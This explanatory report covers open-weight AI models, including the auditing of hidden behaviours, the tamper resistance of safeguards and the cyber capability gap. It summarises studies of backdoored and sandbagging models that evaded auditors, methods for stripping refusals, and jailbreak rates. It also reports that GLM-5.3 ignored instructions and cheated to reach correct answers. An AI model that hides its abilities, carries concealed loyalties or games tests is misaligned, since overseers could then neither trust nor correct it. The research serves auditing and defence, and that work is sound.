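A few organisations publish nearly everything. The best-known example is OLMo, a series of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. Ai2 announced the project in May 2023 and released the first models in February 2024, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026). Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The release included the full training data, code, training logs and copies of the weights from earlier in training, as Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes.

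*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) searched for the training examples that most influenced models to express confidence in their answers. It mainly used OLMo models because the search required knowing what the models were trained on.

Openness about the later stages of a model's development does not make up for secrecy about the earlier ones. *Project Greenhouse* gives the example of DR Tulu, a research assistant whose developers released its weights, code and training data. They built it on an open-weight model whose original training data were not fully available, so outsiders can audit what the developers added but cannot fully audit the model underlying DR Tulu.

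Fully open models are also small. Olmo 3's larger version has about a twentieth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model with 16 billion parameters, and the five models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, released on 30 November 2026, range from 275 million to 2.7 billion. Small models suit researchers with little computing power, and publishing training data means giving up a commercial advantage that a frontier company would want to keep. As a result, the models outsiders can inspect most thoroughly are the least likely to be dangerous, and outsiders have to hope that what they learn applies to larger ones.

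### Whether outsiders can find a planted behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only in response to a particular trigger. It is a hard test for the many-eyes argument because the person who planted it wants reviewers to miss it.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models a secret loyalty to one politician. In about 70% of test conversations that met certain narrow conditions, the altered models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action on the politician's behalf. They behaved normally almost everywhere else. Auditors who could only prompt the models detected nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about. Even then, no method succeeded more than 17% of the time.

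Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated conversations were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was, which would still have been enough to prompt an investigation. These samples are tiny, and other researchers have shown that an attacker can design training data to look innocent. But the result favours fully open models, since outsiders can't check data that a developer has not released.

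Lamerton and Roger did not try to find the loyalty in the weights, but Bulut (2026) tried this with a different backdoor in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*. He trained versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small open-weight model from Google, to write code that secretly sent web requests to the wrong address. A program then subtracted the original weights from the altered ones and worked out which words the change favoured. On a typical page of results, one line showed that where the model was about to write "test", the ending of the correct address, the change favoured "invalid". A language model read this page, along with a description of what the update was supposed to do, and judged whether anything looked wrong.

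It correctly flagged 40 of 47 altered models and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. It did worse when the change was subtler or when Bulut had planted it in a different way.

| Hidden change | Found from the weights |
|---|---|
| Requests go to a different domain | 40 of 47 |
| Requests go to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| The code makes an extra request | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changes | 0 of 12 |
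| Requests go to a different domain, planted with an adapter (a small set of added weights) | 0 of 48 |

Running the models was more effective than reading their weights. A reviewer shown which words each altered model had become more likely to write on six ordinary tasks caught 46 of the 47 models in the main test and 41 of the 48 with adapters. Both methods relied on comparison with a trusted original, which a company does not have when it downloads a new model from an unfamiliar developer. Bulut also did not test an attacker who knew about the method and tried to evade it.

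Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) also found in *AuditBench* that access to a model's internals helped less than one might expect. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and had an AI investigator examine them. The investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that had the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations did less well, partly because the investigator struggled to tell useful signals from noise. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so stronger AI auditors may make better use of such tools.

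Human experts can also fail. In a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained five models. Two were sandbagging (hiding their true abilities during tests) and three were harmless decoys. A second team had to tell them apart. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports that after 160 person-hours of questioning the models and probing their activations, the second team had classified only one correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three decoys.

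The team then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and raised its score to two out of five. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer was enough to bring out a sandbagger's full ability, but it sometimes improved the decoys too. The auditors could therefore remove the deception more reliably than they could recognise it. Access to the weights is useful even so, because a tester who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be does not need to prove that it was hiding anything.

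IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years studying backdoors in AI models through its TrojAI programme. In the final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that statistical analysis of weights works best on small models and becomes much less effective on large, complex ones. Working backwards to find the trigger was more successful but took far more computing power. They consider large language models an unsolved problem, and say that nobody can yet remove a known backdoor and be certain that the model is clean.

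Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for one simple type of model and under a common kind of cryptographic assumption, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with all the weights and training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains the result, which does not extend to language models.

Outsiders can sometimes show that an open-weight model has a hidden fault, but they cannot certify that it has none. Someone who can only use a closed model through its interface can usually check less and has to trust the developer. Open weights also let researchers re-examine an old model with better tools, though by then many people may have been using it for years.

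### What the developer stops seeing

Without logs of how people use an open-weight model, its developer may be unable to tell whether the model wrote a fraudulent email that police have found.

Labels on generated content could help with this, but they are hard to enforce. A hosted service can watermark text by slightly favouring certain words as the model writes. The program that runs the model adds this watermark, so a user with the weights can leave that step out. Researchers have tried training watermarks into the weights instead, but according to Casper and colleagues, these can become undetectable after routine changes such as fine-tuning, merging two models, or compressing the weights to fit on a smaller computer.

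Tracing altered models is another partial remedy. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said an investigator would want to know what an unfamiliar model is, where it came from, who last changed it and how. Statistical tests can already show with little computation whether two models have a common origin, but mapping all the models on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. Current methods are also less reliable when models have been merged or distilled, or when someone has deliberately disguised a model's origin. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found no mention of tracing methods.

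When a model's weights are released, the public loses less visibility into its use than the developer does. Outsiders never see a closed company's logs, only what it chooses to publish about them. With open weights, they can count downloads and study the altered versions that people post. But nobody can track private use, including researchers who want to measure how much harm open models do.

### A model OpenAI withdrew and one it cannot

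In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. People outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and could encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Four months later it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not withdraw those weights if someone found a similar fault in the model. Casper and colleagues use this contrast to show why open models need more care before release.

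The episode is evidence that closed models make faults easier to correct, though less clearly that they make faults easier to find. Outsiders noticed the flattery by using the model, without access to its weights. Central control also helped the fault spread, because OpenAI sent the update to its users without asking each of them. People running a downloaded model would have kept the old version until they decided to change it, and could have fine-tuned a flattering one to be more candid. Once OpenAI withdrew the faulty version, outside researchers could no longer test it to find out what had gone wrong.

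### Deep access for vetted researchers

A developer could try to get the benefits of scrutiny without the risks of release by giving selected researchers deep access to a closed model. The researchers could study its activations and fine-tune it, while the developer kept its logs and could still withdraw the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that for important questions researchers may also need the training data, source code, internal documents and a version of the model without its usual refusals, which would be more than most open-weight developers publish.

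The main danger is theft, because someone who can see enough of a model's internal activity may be able to reconstruct part of its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends that researchers work at the company's offices or send their experiments to its servers, so that the weights never leave the company.

Such access is still rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside evaluators often get only an ordinary interface, and seldom get it more than a few weeks before a model's launch. Access to internal activity, training data or source code is "highly limited". In the sandbagging game, auditors misjudged three of five models even with the weights and 240 person-hours, so a short look through an interface is unlikely to uncover a well-hidden fault.

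The developer usually decides who gets access, what they may examine and for how long. Researchers who depend on the developer's goodwill may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result, and others cannot repeat their experiments without the same permission. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, which would remove much of the conflict of interest but still leave out people it did not think to invite. Much of the work on R1 came from teams that downloaded the model and tested it without asking permission.

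## Whether safeguards can survive in released weights

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can rely only on safeguards built into the weights, and people who download the model can change those. No such safeguard can be permanent, because a group with enough computing power could always train a dangerous model from scratch, so a developer can only make the safeguard difficult to undo. Researchers call this tamper resistance and have measured it for several kinds of safeguard.

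### How refusals come undone

Developers usually teach a model to decline harmful requests late in its training, when it has already learned most of what it knows. This training changes how the model responds but leaves the knowledge in place. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) explains that a small amount of fine-tuning can therefore remove the refusals and expose the underlying abilities. OpenAI confirmed this on gpt-oss before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-tuned version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests.

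Refusals can also weaken by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents may make the model less cautious, and standard tests often miss the change, according to the think tank CFG.

People who want a model without refusals can usually download one that someone else has already altered. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models, and that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. A safeguard therefore has to withstand the most skilled person who wants to remove it and will share the result.

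### Harm from altered models

The best-documented harm involves images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research that identified text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, says that misuse of AI has increased "precipitously". It singles out cyberattacks, sexual abuse material and "nudification", the making of fake nude images. It links powerful open-weight models to many of the incidents but does not estimate what share.

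Nobody has good figures for the total harm. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that harms such as fraud and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. The number of uncensored text models is a poor measure of harm, since some people presumably want them for fiction, security work or other lawful purposes. In July 2025 CFG had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though it warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The evidence is therefore strong for a grave crime that requires little more than an image generator, and much weaker for disasters that would also require expertise and materials.

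The Singapore Consensus describes the science of preventing abusive images as comparatively mature. Developers can remove such material from their training data, and they need safeguards that survive later fine-tuning. The larger obstacle is getting companies to agree on standards and adopt them. Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites also struggle to find all the models that break their rules.

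### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learns something, nobody can recover it just by removing the model's refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing material related to biological threats from the text they used to train language models. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute.

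They needed a cheap way to search hundreds of millions of documents, so they built a filter with two stages:

1. A program looks for words from a list of specialised terms. The researchers had a language model compile the list from 24,453 scientific documents on relevant topics. A document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the training data, as about 91% did.
2. A small AI classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter discards those that score above a set threshold. The researchers had trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples, including ordinary biology texts, so that it would not reject a document just for mentioning a pathogen.

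The classifier accounts for most of the computing used in filtering, because the word search needs so little. It used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search had flagged, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. For another model, they used the same strict filter in the main stage and the full filter, including the classifier, in the final stage.

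The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that specialists wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they hid the list of choices and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

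The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. They performed about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading outside biology.

The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on scientific text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of those later safeguards.

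That is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps takes little work. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra expense, but they expect an attacker to have more trouble finding the right text. The WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly dangerous material might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Nobody has measured how good such a collection would have to be, so any estimate of the defence's strength depends largely on an untested guess about data.

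### When the knowledge is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that non-experts would find hard without help but easy with the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. A model connected to a search engine could find such papers itself.

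How serious this is depends on what the user could have done alone. If a search engine can find a document containing the answer, the user could read it without an AI. The model adds more when the task involves combining many sources or spotting which are wrong. Human experts search their own field better than novices do. The same may be true of models, and if so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with full internet access. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

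O'Brien and colleagues found a partial remedy in circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up. Models with this defence failed the questions even when given the answer. Combining it with filtering also protected against several other attacks that one of the two methods handled badly. But no combination worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

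A closed model's ability to use knowledge supplied to it can be an advantage, because the company could train the model without the dangerous material and connect it to a restricted library only for vetted scientists.

### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with much less apparent effect. It reused GPT-4o's filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs about equally well on general tests but was trained without this cut to its biology data. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort the scores. The biology scores for gpt-oss were about what its general ability would predict, but they should have been noticeably lower if the cut had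 worked.

The two results are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every relevant document and accepted the loss of many harmless ones, whereas OpenAI kept about half of the material in the datasets it cut. A large model may learn a fact from a few mentions, so halving the mentions may make little difference. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini is also rough, because the models may differ in other ways that affect their performance on biology. OpenAI suggested that if extra biology data adds so little, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it.

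Developers rarely specify in model cards how much data they removed or how they checked the result, so a company's statement that it "filtered" its data could describe either approach.

Filtering has also failed when it targeted a type of behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise information to be rude or to go along with a bad request, and may need some examples of harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it. A laboratory technique, by contrast, consists of exact facts that appear in relatively few documents.

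### More precise filters

Discarding whole documents wastes useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of the target documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are actual targets. A developer that wants to catch nearly all the target documents must therefore also discard a good deal of ordinary science.

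Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens in the training data. If a news story contains two sentences about a drug, their method stops the model from learning from those words and keeps the rest of the story. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of related subjects such as biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

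They also found that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as a token-filtered model after training with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Matching a document-filtered model took about one-thirtieth. Both gaps widened as the models grew, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones. Token filtering was also ten times as resistant to later fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

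Any filter makes mistakes, and a few missed documents can teach a model much of what the developer wanted to exclude. Shilov and colleagues address this by confining the dangerous knowledge to a set of parameters, reserved in advance, that can be deleted. Training examples labeled "dangerous" change only those parameters. Examples that the classifier was unsure about can change any parameter, but in practice the dangerous ones mostly affect the reserved parameters too, because the model already handles the subject there. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

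They tried this with biology on a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology to normal took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 to 92 million for filtered models and 13 million for one that had unlearned biology after training. Confining the knowledge was no more tamper-resistant than strict filtering, but it kept more general knowledge for the same loss of biology. It also required about 6% more computing. A developer could keep the complete version for trusted users and release only the reduced one.

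### Two challenges from October 2026

The first challenge comes from specialised biology, where developers already rely on filtering. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as chatbots learn from sentences. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually release the weights. The developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left data on many viruses out of the training set to prevent people from using the models to design dangerous viruses.

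Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering worked better in larger models. As the unfiltered models grew, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models kept 99% of that improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones. Most of the loss was in the family of viruses that includes HIV, and the filtered models were hardly any worse at predicting the effects of mutations in the influenza family.

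The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences. This almost completely restored the abilities they tested and cost no more than about $80 in computing, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, which is mildly encouraging, but the smallest models cost almost nothing to fine-tune. The sequences came from a public database, so an attacker would not face the data shortage that O'Brien and colleagues count on for text models. For protein models, filtering mainly stops people who would use the released version without fine-tuning it.

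The other challenge is to *Deep Ignorance* itself. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show that how much a model knows and how fast it can learn are separate properties. In their simple mathematical example, a model retains no information about a task but learns it in a single training step. Proving that knowledge has been removed from a model therefore does not prove that the model will be slow to relearn it.

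They also found that the gap between the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models could disappear after a change that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers the same. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. Their experimental evidence for this is weaker than their mathematics, since they ran only 293 training steps and repeated each test three times, whereas O'Brien and colleagues ran 10,000 steps. But a safeguard's strength depends on how well it resists the fastest attack, so the original figure now looks like an upper estimate.

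All these experiments also used small models. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as DeepSeek-V3. Filtering seems to remove more from bigger models, but nobody has published a comparable test on a model as large as the leading open-weight ones.

### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering has to happen before training, but a developer may discover a dangerous ability only when it tests the finished model. Retraining the model from scratch would be very expensive. Unlearning is meant to remove the ability from the finished model and leave everything else alone.

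A typical method uses two sets of text, one dangerous and one harmless. The developer adjusts the weights so that the model's internal activity becomes close to noise when it processes the dangerous text, but stays as close as possible to the original when it processes the harmless text. In tamper-resistant training, the developer also simulates attacks and adjusts the weights until those attacks have little effect.

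Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, express the goal as two conditions. In slightly simplified form, let θ₀ be the original weights and θ the weights after the change. U measures useful ability, and M measures dangerous ability when the tester asks questions in format f. The developer wants

U(θ₀) − U(θ) ≤ ε

and, for every format f and every attack a that costs no more than a budget B,

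M(a(θ), f) ≤ τ

The first condition is that the model may lose no more than a small amount of useful ability, ε. The second is that its dangerous ability must stay below a limit, τ, even after the most effective attack the budget allows. If the limit is a score of 30% on a dangerous-knowledge test and the budget is $1,000, a model that scores 26% at release but 60% after a $50 attack fails the second condition.

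The second condition is so hard to meet because it covers "every attack". A developer can train against only the attacks it thinks of, and an attacker can vary the data, length and speed of fine-tuning in many ways. People who invent a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other researchers test the same defences, which Casper and colleagues call second-party testing, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

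Proud and Fram describe a defence that failed against an attack it was not designed for. They trained models to keep refusing after one kind of edit to their weights. After that edit, the models still refused at least 89% of the time, while models with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing altogether. Fine-tuning overcame the refusal training in both kinds of model within eight steps, which was when the researchers first checked.

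The other reason for the poor results is that the model often keeps the knowledge and only stops expressing it. Proud and Fram trained two models to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test. The researchers then offered the models possible answers and asked for a yes or no to each. When the right answer was among them, the models picked it about 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. The test somewhat overstates how much the models retained, because a weaker model supplied the options and was itself usually right. Still, a developer that checked only for refusals would have learned little about how much knowledge remained in its model.

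They had no more success when they tried to make a model forget one skill, programming in Perl, while keeping its ability in Python and Bash. Small changes to one layer of the model cut its Perl ability by about half with no measured harm to its other skills, but fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of what it had lost. Larger changes were hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, which left almost no room to stop at the right moment.

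They also found that rounding a model's weights for release can undo some of the unlearning. Developers usually train with very precise numbers, then round them to make the released file smaller. If unlearning has changed a weight by less than about 0.2% to 0.4%, rounding can erase the change. In two early experiments, the effect was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the versions the researchers had been training. A developer that tests only the training version could therefore overestimate the effect of unlearning on the released model.

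None of the unlearning methods they tried both removed an ability selectively and kept it from returning. They conclude that unlearning alone cannot justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

The table compares the main approaches. The teams used different models, subjects and attacks, so the figures give only a rough ranking.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | Later training it withstood | Main weakness |
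|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the finished model to decline | Often only dozens of steps | The knowledge stays in the weights |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Suppresses knowledge in the finished model | Several hundred steps in second-party tests | Fails against unexpected attacks and can harm useful skills |
| Document filtering | Leaves whole documents out of training | Up to 10,000 steps | The model can use knowledge in the prompt |
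| Token filtering | Leaves out individual words | About 10 times as much as unlearning | Tested only on small models |
| Confining knowledge | Trains it into parameters that the developer then deletes | About 7 times as much as unlearning | Slower training, and tested only on a very small model |

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is specialised, factual and of little use to most people. Much of the biology relevant to weapons fits this description. It appears in a small fraction of documents, which a program can find by searching for distinctive terms. A model without this knowledge can still write emails, translate contracts and explain photosynthesis.

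Filtering training data also makes a model less useful to people who need the removed knowledge. A researcher designing a vaccine may want help with the same viruses that worry biosecurity experts. A narrower filter would affect less of this work, but Casper and colleagues find that filtering has lasted better when developers removed an entire scientific field than when they targeted a niche topic. One likely reason is that a model can learn much of a missing niche topic from related texts.

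Hacking has no such boundary, because an engineer who repairs a flaw in a program must first find it and understand what an attacker could do with it, which are also the first steps of an attack. A model trained without any descriptions of security flaws would be a poor assistant for the people who protect hospitals and banks. It would also be more likely to write insecure code, because it would not have learned what to avoid. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an open problem for filtering.

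Hacking also depends more on general skill than on rare facts. A good programmer who has never attacked a system can learn a lot from public manuals, and a model with strong programming ability could do the same from documents in its prompt. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove much of the model's programming ability, which is one of the main reasons people use these models.

The Perl experiments suggest that unlearning would face the same difficulty. When Proud and Fram changed every layer of the model and tried to stop at the right moment, three of five runs damaged its Bash ability before it had lost enough Perl. They then added Bash to the material they were trying to protect, and the same thing happened in all five new runs. Removing a model's ability to attack networks would probably be harder still, because Perl and Bash are separate languages, while the code that tests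 a company's network for weaknesses can be identical to the code that breaks into it.

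## How soon open models gain dangerous abilities, and whom that helps

Open-weight models have become better at hacking as their programming has improved, but closed models have reached the same levels first. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, people can use the ability only under the closed developer's controls, so hospitals, banks and software makers have that long to prepare.

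### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tasks, finding the closed models that scored about as well as the open-weight one, and counting the months between the release dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses this method with two kinds of test.

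One test used 70 short cybersecurity tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. They range from tasks suited to a data analyst who knows little about security to ones that call for an expert with ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

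The other was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break through by itself. In one, The Last Ones, the model starts inside a company network of about 20 machines and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It is also hard to tell whether a model stalled because it could not hack the next machine or because it could not sustain a long plan.

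AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months from the combined results. It had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

An attacker who waits for the open-weight model also pays less. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

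### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July, a few days before its weights were due for release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

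The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from causing a crash to running the attacker's code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the best closed models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on this one benchmark, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

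The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the weakness. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a rival that trains on Claude's output would collect few answers to them. If that is right, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skills to open-weight ones. But Z.ai soon showed that a developer could build an open-weight model with such skills anyway.

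Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing with selected partners. According to KrASIA, the company called the model's cyber abilities "emergent", a by-product of longer and more varied training in software development. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had also let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A developer can use either method without copying anyone's answers about hacking.

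Irregular, an AI security firm, later tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, and Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that it had cheated. A model that cheats by finding a shortcut to the answer can look more skilled than it is.

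In October, Epoch AI compared GLM-5.3 with earlier models on an index that combines several cyber benchmarks. Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored about as high as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

### Anthropic's warning and the replies to it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. The company gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In late September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind, and that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse."

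In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting service, since anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the open-weight model of that name built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview. That would put GLM-5.3 almost level with Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced the latter. Besides Anthropic, CAISI and Irregular also found GLM-5.3 strong, and both rated it the best open-weight model they had tested for hacking.

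Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied on 6 October. According to Blanco, he argued that more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and that this weakened the case for banning open models. Epoch AI recounts that sceptics had already made a similar point about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, noting that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had not led to catastrophe.

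The absence of a known disaster is evidence against the most alarming predictions, and it becomes stronger every month. After one month it was still weak, because criminals need time to build a new tool into their operations, and investigators who find an intrusion often cannot tell which model the attacker used, if any. GPT-5.5 is a poor comparison because it is a closed model, so OpenAI could act against attackers who used it.

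Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that open models will become good enough, at a fraction of the price, to ruin closed developers' profit margins. Z.ai uses hacking ability as a selling point. Baptista and Chen report that the company presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restrictions on access to Mythos. Lambert has helped build open models. These interests are a reason to prefer the government institutes' tests where those tests address the same questions.

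### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the December tests

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Moonshot described how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits, an account that Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called frank and unusual for a launch announcement.

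AISI then tested the model on three new ranges with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

| Range | Starting point and defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
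|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Finished 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside the network, with one vulnerable website to attack and patched machines behind it | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none, but reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | A reviewed network with no known way in | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

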